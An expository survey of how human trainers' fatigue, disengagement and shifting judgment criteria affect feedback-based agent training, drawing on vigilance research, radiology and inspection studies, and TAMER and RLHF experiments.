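# How trainer fatigue and disengagement shape what an agent learns

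## How human feedback trains an agent, and where attention enters

Learning from human feedback is used to train a computer program or robot when nobody can define good behavior exactly in code. A person watches the machine act and judges what it does, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behavior to fit those judgments. Researchers use this approach to train robot arms, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots. The outcome depends on the person as well as the algorithm. Someone who has judged similar clips for an hour may judge less carefully than at the start, or may stop looking, while the algorithm keeps learning from their judgments. Such changes in the person are called trainer fatigue and disengagement.

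*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a small-scale example of this process, in which a system called HIL-SERL was used to teach a robot arm to fit a solid-state drive into a computer motherboard. The researchers first recorded 20 to 30 demonstrations by remote control and trained an image classifier that gives a reward only when the drive is in place. The arm then practiced for an hour while an operator watched with a 3D mouse in hand. When the arm got stuck or started to go wrong, the operator took over, steered it back and let go. Takeovers were frequent and long at first but became rare and brief, and in the plotted training runs, the share of time steps under human control eventually reached zero.

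With those takeovers, the arm succeeded in every attempt at inserting a memory card and at fitting a car dashboard panel. When the team left them out and supplied 200 demonstrations instead, it succeeded in 48 percent of the memory card attempts and none of the dashboard attempts.

A takeover rate of zero could mean that the arm no longer needed help or that the operator had stopped giving it. Luo and colleagues could tell that the arm no longer needed help because they tested it after training in 100 separate trials, and it placed the drive in all of them.

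### Agents, policies and four forms of feedback

An agent is a program that repeatedly receives observations and responds with actions. Its policy is its current rule for choosing an action in each situation, and training changes that rule. An agent run, or trajectory, is the full sequence of observations and actions on one task. For the robot arm, a run is a few seconds of camera images and movements, while for an agent that writes software it can be hundreds of commands. The trainer is the person whose feedback the learning algorithm uses.

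Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, catalog many kinds of feedback, from button presses to pointing at objects. Four forms matter most for the study of attention:

- Numeric reward: the trainer scores what the agent has just done, for instance with one key for good and another for bad.
- Comparison: the trainer sees two outputs and picks the better one.
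- Correction: the trainer takes over, or supplies the action that the agent should have taken.
- Approval: the agent proposes an action, such as deleting a file, and waits for the trainer to allow or refuse it.

The effect of inattention depends on the type of feedback. Trainers give rewards and corrections on their own initiative, so a trainer who looks away mostly gives none. Comparisons and approval requests prompt the trainer for an answer, and a trainer who has stopped looking can still click one. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues treat the frequency and quality of feedback as separate dimensions, and a trainer's attention can affect either.

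### Learning from numeric reward

The simplest method for numeric reward is TAMER, which Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, tried out on the puzzle game Tetris and on a driving task. TAMER treats the trainer as having a judgment function H, which gives every pair of situation and action a score, and builds an estimate of it, written Ĥ. After each key press the program subtracts the score that Ĥ predicted from the score that the trainer gave, and adjusts Ĥ to shrink the difference. It then picks the action with the highest predicted score:

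chosen action = the action that maximizes Ĥ(situation, action)

If the trainer presses nothing, Ĥ doesn't change. Nine people trained Tetris agents this way, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game on average. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) later extended the method to much richer inputs, using a deep neural network as the predictor.

TAMER uses only the next predicted score, whereas most reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) adds up rewards far into the future. Knox and Stone justify this by arguing that a person who judges a move has already considered where it leads, and responds within moments. In the driving task, where the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, they credited each key press to the actions between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. They explicitly assume "an attentive human trainer". A trainer who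 responds late, or to a general impression of how the game is going, attaches scores to the wrong actions, and Ĥ is trained on those scores like any others.

### Learning from comparisons

Comparisons need an extra step, because "this one is better" is not yet a score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of an agent in action. From the choices they fitted a reward model, a network that assigns a number to each moment of behavior. If R₁ and R₂ are the totals for the two clips, the model gives the probability that a person prefers the first as

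P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

When two clips have equal total predicted reward, each has a 50 percent predicted chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to 88 percent. Fitting adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to collect as much predicted reward as it can. The changed policy produces new clips, which people then compare. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make.

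The trainer's judgments affect the policy only through this reward model, and people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment. A careless label therefore affects more than the pair of clips it belongs to, because the model generalizes from it to behavior that no person sees.

Language models learn from comparisons in much the same way, with two answers to a prompt in place of two clips. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes the standard method, which uses the same formula and adds a penalty when the policy drifts too far from a reference model. This procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is now one of several stages in training a language model, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. AI systems have taken over part of the judging, but according to Lambert, the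 leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Fatigue, disengagement, satisficing and vigilance decrement

Everyday speech would call almost anything that goes wrong with the robot operator's concentration "losing focus". Research on the subject needs finer terms.

Fatigue is a decline in the ability to judge well that builds up with time on a task and recovers with rest. A fatigued operator may be trying as hard as ever. Disengagement is a withdrawal of effort or presence for any reason, such as boredom, trust in the arm, or a message to answer. A disengaged operator could still judge well, but rest may not restore their effort.

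Trainers satisfice when they give less feedback once the agent seems good enough. This is a form of disengagement, but the agent's performance triggers it, and it can be a sensible use of the trainer's time. Knox and colleagues expected people who knew they were teaching to satisfice heavily, but in their experiment these people gave feedback about as often as people who believed they were critiquing a recording.

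The vigilance decrement is people's tendency to detect fewer rare signals, or respond to them more slowly, as a watching task goes on. The term describes this pattern whatever its cause, which might be fatigue or boredom. Satisficing need not produce the pattern, because an operator who sees the arm wobble and decides to let it pass has still detected the signal. The training record would look the same if the operator had missed the wobble, since neither case produces feedback.

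### Why attention is a hidden variable

A trainer's attention is a hidden variable, meaning that it influences the data without appearing in them. For each comparison, Christiano and colleagues recorded the two clips and the person's choice, but not whether the person had watched both clips.

Let the attention rate, written a, be the probability that the trainer examined an item before judging it. The remaining judgments are lapses: random answers, or shortcuts such as always choosing the clip on the left. Christiano and colleagues made some allowance for error by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. In the present notation, the probability of choosing the first clip becomes

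a × P(first preferred) + (1 − a) × ½, with a = 0.9

This keeps a single odd answer from distorting the model too much. But the value stays the same from the first comparison to the last, and no one can tell from the choices alone whether it is right. Suppose a trainer chooses the first clip in 73 percent of similar pairs. A fully attentive trainer would do this if the first clip's reward were higher by 1. A trainer who examined only 60 percent of the pairs and guessed on the rest would do it if the reward were higher by 2.

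Takeovers are ambiguous in the same way. If a robot is in trouble 20 percent of the time and its operator steps in on nine of every ten occasions, the takeover rate is 18 percent. If that rate later falls to 9 percent, the robot may be in trouble half as often, or the operator may be stepping in on fewer than half of the occasions.

Robotics papers commonly treat a decline in human intervention as a sign that the policy is improving. *ARMADA* (2025), on a system for supervising several robots at once, states that reliance on human intervention should decline as the policy improves, and reports a drop of 23.3 percentage points over three rounds. That expectation is reasonable, but a decline does not necessarily mean the policy has improved, and other recent results show that the share of intervention depends on much more than the policy's quality. In *I3L* (2026), three operators with different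 amounts of experience each trained a robot to hang up mugs. The share of intervention fell for all three, but it started at about 16 percent for two of them and at 35 percent for the third. *Mulligan* (2026) compares two ways of collecting training data and finds similar shares of human control for both, even though the resulting policies had different success rates in separate tests.

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. They found that people stepped in when progress had stalled over a stretch of time, and that single bad actions did not explain the takeovers. They then built a simple model of a supervisor, which measures how much the robot's estimated prospects of success have improved over the last k steps. If the gain is below a threshold, the simulated person intervenes with probability α, and otherwise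 with probability β.

The model holds both probabilities constant, so it cannot represent a tiring supervisor, whose α would fall during a session. This simplification did no visible harm for the model's intended purpose. The model ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as trials with real people did, although that agreement does not test whether α drifts.

A trainer's attention changes along with the agent's policy, which makes inattention harder to handle than if it were constant and added a known amount of noise. The trainer is fresh when judging the untrained agent's clumsy behavior, but has already worked for a long time when the agent is nearly finished and its remaining faults are rarer and often subtler. With a fixed set of recordings, an organizer could shuffle the order to spread the lapses evenly over early and late behavior. This isn't possible when the agent learns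 during the session, because its late behavior doesn't exist until it has learned from the early feedback.

Collecting all the feedback in advance is a poor way to avoid the problem. Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward model only to comparisons from the beginning of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless repeating volleys.

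Feedback also changes over a session for reasons other than fading attention. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, though they had not tested the idea. With such policy-dependent feedback, a trainer praises an action early on but is indifferent to the same action later. Christiano and colleagues reduced feedback deliberately, halving the rate at which they requested comparisons each time the training time doubled. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report that people tend to give less feedback as time passes, and they advise designers to take fatigue into account, but a decline in feedback is not enough by itself to establish that fatigue is the cause.

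### Three time scales

"Late" can mean late in a run, late in a session, or late in a job that lasts for weeks, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others.

When runs are long, a reviewer's attention may depend on how far into the run they are. A clip of one or two seconds is too short for attention to fade, but a person who checks a software agent's work command by command reaches the last command only after reading all the earlier ones. The agent's policy changes little or not at all within a single run, so if the reviewer catches fewer errors toward the end, the agent's learning probably isn't the reason. Fatigue could explain the drop, but the late errors may also be harder to spot.

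The timescale within a session is minutes to hours. The experiments of Christiano and colleagues took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), which tested HIL-SERL against a newer method on five tasks, training took a little over an hour on average and more than two hours on the hardest task. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes HIL-SERL for needing human intervention throughout training. Fatigue, satisficing and real improvement in the agent are hardest to tell apart at this timescale. A break can help separate them, because rest restores a tired trainer's capacity but leaves the policy unchanged if training also pauses.

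Over weeks of work, trainers can recover from short-term fatigue on nights and weekends, but boredom and habit may still build up. Practice may also make trainers faster and more accurate. Their own taste may shift too, and Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labeling on people's preferences among the field's open questions. By the tenth week, the agent may also be a different version from the one the trainer first judged, which makes that week's labels hard to compare with the first week's.

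## How attention declines during long watching tasks

Psychologists have studied attention most closely over minutes to hours, the length of a typical training session. The research began during the Second World War, when British aircrews hunting German submarines missed more of the blips on their radar screens the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and motivated. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, and he published his first results in 1948.

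### Mackworth's clock test

Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the simpler display that Mackworth used in place of the radar screen. A 6-inch pointer moved around a blank white face in equal steps, one per second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and the observer had to report each skip, so about one movement in a hundred was a signal.

*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on monitoring by tank crews, describes a study in which people watched for one or two hours. Their detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour, then declined more slowly until the end of the second hour. Another group took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes, and their performance recovered completely.

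Mackworth also had some observers wait for a telephone message, which came an hour into the two-hour watch and urged them to try harder. Waiting for the call lowered their performance overall, but they detected many more skips after it came. Other observers had a second display, on which an aircraft entered a supposed danger zone after an hour. Mackworth had told them to expect more signals at that point, but the warning made no difference.

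The phone call gave nobody any rest, but the people who received it could still detect skips that they had been missing. Relief from fatigue may therefore not be the only reason a break helped. A pause also interrupts boredom, so a trainer's improvement after one is weaker evidence of fatigue than it appears.

### Which tasks show the decline

*Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) gathered 37 studies in which people watched for a simple visual signal. When the signal was stationary, such as a light growing brighter, detection declined slightly, and the decline was essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Detection declined more for moving signals like Mackworth's pointer, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes as well as failing attention.

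Teichner concluded that no available study met his original standards. Most experimenters had given their observers little practice, and few had measured how well the same people detected the signal when fresh. Many had also averaged their results over periods of 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the fastest part of the decline, since at least half of the final loss typically occurs within the first 15 minutes.

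In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) note that average performance usually drops steeply and then levels off, but individuals seldom follow such a smooth curve. A training system that assumed the same decline for every trainer would therefore be wrong about most of them.

When ordinary events follow one another quickly, people detect fewer signals and their performance declines more over time, even if experimenters keep the proportion of signals the same. People are much less likely to miss signals that stay in view than brief ones, and the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that their detection of lasting signals does not decline. A robot's momentary wobble is a brief signal, while a faulty line of code stays on the screen until somebody reads it.

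Studies conflict on how task complexity affects the decline. In one experiment, people had to monitor three displays at once, and their performance fell from the first signal onward. In others, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. Training can prevent the decline. In another experiment, people performed steadily for the whole session after several hundred practice trials had made detection nearly automatic.

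### Sensitivity, criterion and lapses

People can miss more signals for several reasons, and the detection rate alone cannot distinguish them. In the early 1960s, vigilance researchers began using signal detection theory to do so. The theory assumes that every event gives the observer some amount of evidence for a signal. Signals give more evidence on average than other events, but the amounts overlap, so the observer needs a threshold, called the criterion, above which to report a signal.

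Let H be the hit rate, the share of signals that the observer reports, and F the false alarm rate, the share of ordinary events that the observer wrongly reports as signals. The function z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.90) = 1.28. The two measures are

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

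Sensitivity, d', measures how well the observer tells signals from ordinary events. For a trainer, a signal would be a fault in the agent's behavior. The criterion, c, is zero when misses and false alarms are equally common, and it rises as the observer becomes more reluctant to report a signal.

Suppose a fresh trainer reports 90 percent of faults and wrongly objects to 10 percent of sound actions. Later, the trainer reports only 75 percent of faults. The table shows three ways this could happen.

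| State of the trainer | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Stricter criterion | 0.75 | 0.03 | 2.56 | 0.60 |
| Lower sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.35 | 0 |
| Lapses | 0.75 | 0.08 | 2.06 | 0.35 |

A trainer with a stricter criterion sees faults as clearly as before but needs more evidence before objecting. Asking that trainer to report doubtful cases might restore the number of faults caught, but with more false alarms. The same instruction would do little for a trainer whose sensitivity has fallen, because that trainer is less able to tell faults from sound actions.

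In the last row, the trainer examines five of every six actions as accurately as before and lets the sixth pass without looking, an attention rate of 0.83. Both H and F shrink by a sixth. The formulas then show lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, although neither has changed while the trainer is looking. Klein and Feltmate (2025) point out in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of 75 years of this research, that stretches of inattention are hard to distinguish from real changes of this kind.

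Early researchers largely disagreed about whether sensitivity falls at all during long watching tasks. In 1963, Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that it fell clearly when people watched a moving clock hand for brief pauses. In 1965, Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that it stayed constant when people watched for slightly brighter flashes. In 1977, the psychologist John Swets summarized several dozen experiments and reported that observers consistently adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal as time passed, while sensitivity fell less often.

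In 1979, Raja Parasuraman proposed that sensitivity (d') falls when observers must compare each event with a remembered standard and events come quickly. He had people listen either for a tone inside a burst of noise, where each event contained everything needed for the judgment, or for a tone slightly louder than usual, where they had to remember the usual loudness. Events came at 15 or 30 per minute. Hits and false alarms fell in every condition, but d' fell only for people who did the loudness task at 30 events per minute.

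Choosing between two clips shown side by side requires little memory, whereas scoring a single clip means comparing it with a remembered idea of good behavior. If Parasuraman's rule applied to clips as well as tones, trainers who score clips quickly would be at greater risk of losing sensitivity. This is only an analogy, and later evidence complicated the rule. In a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 conditions from 42 studies, See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in the large majority of conditions, with a median loss of 0.55 standard deviations. Faster events greatly increased the loss in some kinds of task but slightly reduced it in others.

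Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that many of these losses were artifacts. People make almost no false alarms in an easy task, so if they adopt a stricter criterion, their hits fall but their false alarms barely can, and the calculated d' drops even if sensitivity has not changed. The team asked people to watch a stream of words for four-legged animals and, for one group, mixed in the names of other animals to provoke more false alarms. When they analyzed only the responses to targets and these lures, they found that the criterion had shifted but sensitivity had not. Critics replied that Thomson's team had ignored much of the earlier literature. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, share the concern that common vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms for reliable estimates.

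Researchers can better distinguish the causes of missed signals by varying signal strength and plotting how often people report a signal at each strength. A stricter criterion shifts the curve toward stronger signals, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower its top end because people then miss even signals that anyone looking would notice.

McCarley and Yamani (2021) used this method in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* to compare the first and last parts of a visual task done by 99 young adults. They found evidence of a stricter criterion, lower sensitivity and more lapses. But when other researchers applied the method to a large existing data set, lapses better explained the apparent loss of sensitivity.

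In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026) then ran a larger experiment in which 356 people judged whether the gap between two small marks exceeded a set size. The marks appeared 40 times a minute in moving visual noise, conditions the team chose to encourage a loss of sensitivity. Participants' criterion became stricter and their lapses increased, but the statistical evidence was decisively against a loss of sensitivity. The team also reanalyzed data from an earlier study and traced its apparent loss of sensitivity to a badly specified model.

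The best current evidence therefore points to reluctance to report and lapses in attention more than to a reduced ability to see faults. A trainer who is reluctant to report will let borderline faults pass first, while one whose attention lapses will miss faults of every size.

### Rival explanations

The oldest explanation still in wide use is that watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource faster than the brain can replace it. In support of this, Hemmerich and colleagues note that performance often falls faster when a task is more demanding, and that lack of sleep makes the decline worse.

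According to underload theories, by contrast, watching is too dull to hold attention, so people begin to respond mechanically or think about something else. Two findings support these theories. People can do worse on an easy watching task than on two tasks at once, and they report more off-task thoughts as time goes on. *Mind wandering is associated with worsening attentional vigilance* (2024) also supports models in which mind-wandering contributes to the decline.

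Evidence about task difficulty alone is not enough to choose between these theories, because performance may decline when a task is either very easy or very hard. In one experiment, people's performance declined under low and high mental load but held steady at an intermediate load, although attempts to replicate this result have not always succeeded.

Thomson and colleagues proposed the resource-control theory in 2015 to explain both sets of findings. They assumed that a person's mental resources stay constant and that the mind wanders by default. In their account, keeping attention on the task takes active control, and as this control weakens, more of the resources go to unrelated thoughts. There is little direct evidence that control weakens. In one study, people whose control declined more also tended to show a larger vigilance decrement, but the correlation was small, and another study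 found no decline in control.

A related account treats attention as a choice. People weigh the value of staying on the task against that of doing or thinking about something else, usually without realizing it. Over an hour of watching with few signals and no reward, the alternatives become more attractive. On this view, people could keep watching well if it were worth more to them.

Experiments on motivation best separate these explanations, because encouragement should not restore a depleted resource. Mackworth's phone call is an early example. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe two recent studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced both the decline in performance and the growth of mind-wandering or media use during the task. Rewards also help, although in one experiment the improvement was short-lived.

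People also stay more attentive when they are told how well they are doing. In an 18-minute experiment reported in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations among people who received no feedback and by 0.40 among those who received it periodically. Trainers usually get no such feedback, because the agent is measured against their own judgments.

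A simple depletion theory fits these results poorly. It also predicts that people get worse at telling signals from noise over time, which McCarley and colleagues looked for and did not find. Depletion may still contribute, and the effect of sleep loss shows that a person's physical state matters. Klein and Feltmate expect no single explanation to succeed, because several causes can act at once and their proportions vary by task. Still, much of the decline in the first hour looks more like disengagement than fatigue.

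Some of the change may come from people learning how rare the signals are, rather than from failing attention. Experimenters often let people practice with frequent signals and then test them with rare ones. At first people expect too many signals and report too many. As they learn the true rate, they report fewer, so their hits fall along with their false alarms. The psychologist A. Craig's 1978 review of 30 studies supported this explanation for much of the shift in people's criterion for reporting a signal.

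### What happens when faults become rare

Similarly, faults become rarer as an agent improves, which can change the trainer's judgments whether or not the trainer is tired.

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of baggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. Alan Baddeley and W. P. Colquhoun found something similar in 1969, when they asked people to look for a slightly larger disk in a row of six. People who saw fewer targets made fewer hits and fewer false alarms, which is consistent with rarity making them more reluctant to report.

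If these miss rates applied to a trainer reviewing 10,000 agent runs, the trainer would miss 350 of 5,000 faults when half the runs were faulty, and 30 of 100 when one run in a hundred was. As faults became rarer, the trainer would miss fewer in total but would correct a smaller share of the faults the agent still had.

Other experiments show an effect in the opposite direction. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers warned them or paid them to stay consistent. People also broadened their categories in this way when they judged whether faces looked threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

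A trainer who behaved like Levari's participants would start to object to actions that had seemed acceptable earlier. This would look like the rising standards that Knox and Stone suspected, but the trainer would not have raised them deliberately. The learning algorithm would receive contradictory labels for the same behavior, even if the trainer was paying full attention.

The two effects push the criterion in opposite directions, partly because the tasks differ. A searcher has to find a well-defined object in clutter and can give up too early, while Levari's participants looked directly at each dot and only had to decide what to call it. Checking a long run for one wrong command is more like searching, while rating the tone of a short answer is more like judging dots.

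Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback Moderates the Effect of Prevalence on Perceptual Decisions*, found that people who were told after each judgment whether it was correct became more reluctant to report rare targets, while people who weren't told began to count more things as targets. Most trainers aren't told whether their judgments are correct, so they may be more likely to count too many things as faults than too few when a fault is in plain view but vaguely defined.

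### Evidence from radiologists, inspectors and graders

Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where experimenters give a pointless watching task to people who gain nothing by doing it well. Hemmerich and colleagues disagree, citing realistic studies of automated driving in which drivers became worse at detecting critical events, and similar results from surveillance and military monitoring. But results from studies of experts at their ordinary work are more mixed.

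Breast screening in England is an unusually good setting for testing whether attention declines, because two readers examine each woman's mammograms, working in batches. If readers get worse during a batch, two who follow the same order will be at their weakest on the same women. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of almost 1.2 million women at 46 centers. The researchers randomly assigned batches so that the second reader followed either the first reader's order or its reverse. Readers detected cancer in 0.88 percent of women with the reversed order and 0.87 percent with the same order, a difference that chance could easily explain.

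The trial tested a remedy, so its result doesn't show whether the readers' performance had declined. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues examined this in *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer* (2024), which followed 360 readers through their batches. As they went on, the readers became faster and their false-alarm rate (F) fell, while the share of cancers they found (H) did not change significantly. In signal detection theory, this means their ability to discriminate improved.

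Hemmerich and colleagues suggest that the stakes could help explain this, since a missed cancer matters more than a missed clock skip. Another possible reason is that radiologists usually control the pace of their work, and the same paper reports that people perform better when they do. The result is a reason not to assume a standard fatigue curve. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) assume one in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, where they simulate experts whose accuracy briefly rises and then falls with each case.

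A whole working day may have a different effect from a batch. Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (*Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy*, 2010) had 40 radiologists look for fractures in bone images before and after a day of clinical reading. After the day's reading, the radiologists were slightly less accurate and their eyes focused less well.

Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analyzed thousands of food safety inspections and found that inspectors cited fewer violations the more hours they had already spent inspecting that day. Inspectors also cited fewer when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time. Fatigue could account for the first pattern, but the second looks more like a wish to go home. The order of visits was not randomized, so this evidence is weaker than that of the mammogram trial.

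The inspectors also cited more violations at a business when the previous one they visited had poor compliance. If trainers react the same way, their feedback on one run will depend partly on the run before it, and shuffling the order would spread this influence without removing it.

People don't always become more lenient during a long session. In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias and System-Induced Surname Initial Disparity*, Wang, Pei and Li studied university grades from Canvas, course software that lists students' work alphabetically by default. Students with surnames late in the alphabet received slightly lower grades, with a gap of about 0.6 points out of 100 between the two ends. When graders worked in reverse alphabetical order, the disadvantage moved to students at the start of the alphabet, which suggests that the order of grading caused it. Students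 graded later also received more negative comments and questioned their grades more often. The inspectors reported fewer faults as the day went on, but the graders became harsher, so a designer who wants to correct for a trainer's long session cannot know in advance which way to adjust.

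## What happens to feedback when people train agents

A trainer's feedback changes what the agent does next, whereas a radar operator's or mammogram reader's decisions don't change the next image. Trainers may therefore give less feedback because the agent has improved, as well as because their attention has declined.

Researchers often say that trainers typically give plenty of feedback at the start of training and very little later. *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2016) summarizes earlier studies of TAMER this way. Several experiments show this decline, but at least one shows the reverse.

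### Amount, sign and timing

Cobot was an early agent that learned from human reward in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people met and talked. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues report in *Cobot* that 254 users gave it 3,171 rewards and punishments over five months of training. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi cite Cobot among the systems whose users gave less feedback as time went on. But the average user gave only about 12 rewards or punishments, which is hardly enough to cause fatigue. Waning curiosity or satisfaction with the agent seems a more likely reason, although a few users may have given much more feedback than the average.

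Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, expected a similar decline but found an increase. They asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake. Participants dragged a bar up for praise or down for criticism and trained for as long as they thought necessary. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how well Sophie then baked alone. On average they gave 0.77 rewards per action, and this ratio rose over the first three quarters of training. In interviews, participants said they gave more feedback once they realized it was helping. The published trend leaves out the last quarter, so feedback may still have fallen at the end, when Sophie was most competent.

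Participants did give fewer rewards attached to a particular object, such as the bowl, as training went on. The learning algorithm ignored which object they had chosen. Many people tried these rewards early on and then stopped, and many explained that the rewards did not seem to work. So people may give less feedback because they think it has no effect, even if they are neither tired nor satisfied with the agent.

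In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Bignold, Cruz and colleagues asked 20 students to help a simulated car learn to climb a hill. The car's engine is too weak to climb directly, so it has to rock back and forth to gain speed. Ten students approved or disapproved of the car's last action, and ten recommended its next one. Students responded especially often in states that the car reached only once it had learned to drive well, and these tended to be the last states they responded to before ending the session. Their feedback therefore seems to have stopped abruptly rather than tapered off.

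A group average can show feedback declining gradually even when no individual trainer tapered off. Suppose ten trainers respond to every action and quit at different times. If the average counts those who have left as giving no feedback, it falls each time someone quits. The time at which a trainer quits also doesn't show why they quit. Bignold and colleagues let each session run until the participant believed the car had learned or got tired of giving advice, so session length reflects both satisficing and fatigue.

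People also tend to praise more than they criticize. Praise made up 69.8 percent of the feedback to Sophie and 66 percent of the evaluations of the car. Most of Sophie's trainers favored praise even in the first quarter of training, well before the robot behaved correctly, so they were not just responding to good performance. Some said they believed the robot would learn better from positive feedback.

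Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report that people praise agents less over time, and they count this as a decline in the quality of feedback. That interpretation is questionable, because a trainer who stops praising an agent for what it does reliably may be judging it as well as ever. The balance of praise and criticism also depends on how the agent reacts. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe later work by Thomaz and Breazeal in which the agent tried to undo its last action whenever a person criticized it. People then criticized the agent more, and it performed well with less feedback.

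The timing of feedback also causes problems. TAMER attributes feedback to something the agent has just done, but 15 of Sophie's 18 trainers rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. No correct step could have earned that reward, so Thomaz and colleagues interpreted it as a hint about what to pick up next.

In the car experiment, students' recommendations were almost twice as accurate as their evaluations, and Bignold and colleagues suspect delay was the reason. An untrained car chooses its actions more or less at random, so late approval may be credited to a different action from the one the student liked. A recommendation to accelerate left is usually still right a moment later. If fatigue slowed a trainer's responses, it could turn correct evaluations into wrong labels in the same way, though the experiment did not test this.

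### Trying to draw more feedback in Tetris

Knox and colleagues ran two experiments in which university students trained TAMER agents to play Tetris by rewarding or punishing the placement of each piece. The first compared 27 students who knew they were teaching with 30 who believed they were critiquing a recording. The teachers showed none of the expected satisficing, and both groups' agents learned about equally well.

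An experiment can fail to find a difference because it was too small, so the team calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The observed feedback frequencies were 4.67 times as probable if the student's role made no difference as if it did. The factor for the agents' performance was 4.28. Researchers commonly treat a value above 3 as substantial evidence.

The instructions may have left little room for satisficing, though. The team told students to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move, which covers almost every move. For the second experiment, the team asked them to press a key only if they felt it necessary to reward or punish the agent, and feedback became less frequent. Anyone comparing feedback rates between projects could mistake the effect of such wording for a difference in engagement.

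The second experiment tested whether trainers would give more feedback if the agent played worse whenever their feedback waned. After each piece, the program updated two running totals, n and m:

n ← 0.2n + 1 if the trainer responded, or 0.2n if not

m ← 0.2m + 1

feedback frequency = n / m

A trainer who had responded to every piece for some time had a feedback frequency of 1. The frequency dropped to 0.2 after one piece without a response and to 0.04 after two. At lower frequencies, the agent was more likely to choose a placement that its model rated poorly. The agent therefore reacted to pauses of a few seconds, which don't necessarily mean that the trainer had lost interest.

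Thirty students trained agents that reacted in this way. Another 19 trained ordinary agents, which always chose the placement with the highest predicted score. The remaining 30 trained agents whose errors depended on the feedback frequency of a matched student in the reactive group. This last group served to distinguish the effect of bad play in general from that of bad play that followed the trainer's own lack of feedback.

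In the full sample, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. The ordinary agents learned significantly better than the reactive (p = 0.015) and matched (p = 0.024) agents. The researchers tested all the agents without deliberate errors, so the gap reflects what they had learned.

Knox and colleagues then repeated the analysis with only the students whose agents consistently cleared more than 10 lines per game. They reasoned that a deliberate error stands out only if the agent otherwise plays well. Among these students, the reactive group gave more feedback than the ordinary group, but the difference was marginally significant (p < 0.1).

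The paper presents deliberately worse play as a demonstrated way to increase feedback, but these results don't establish that. The full sample shows no significant increase, and the restricted analysis loses the benefit of random assignment. It kept 16 of the 19 students with ordinary agents but only 10 of the 30 in each of the other groups, partly because removing one student also removed their matched partner. Students who successfully trained an error-prone agent may have been unusually diligent and might have given more feedback in any group.

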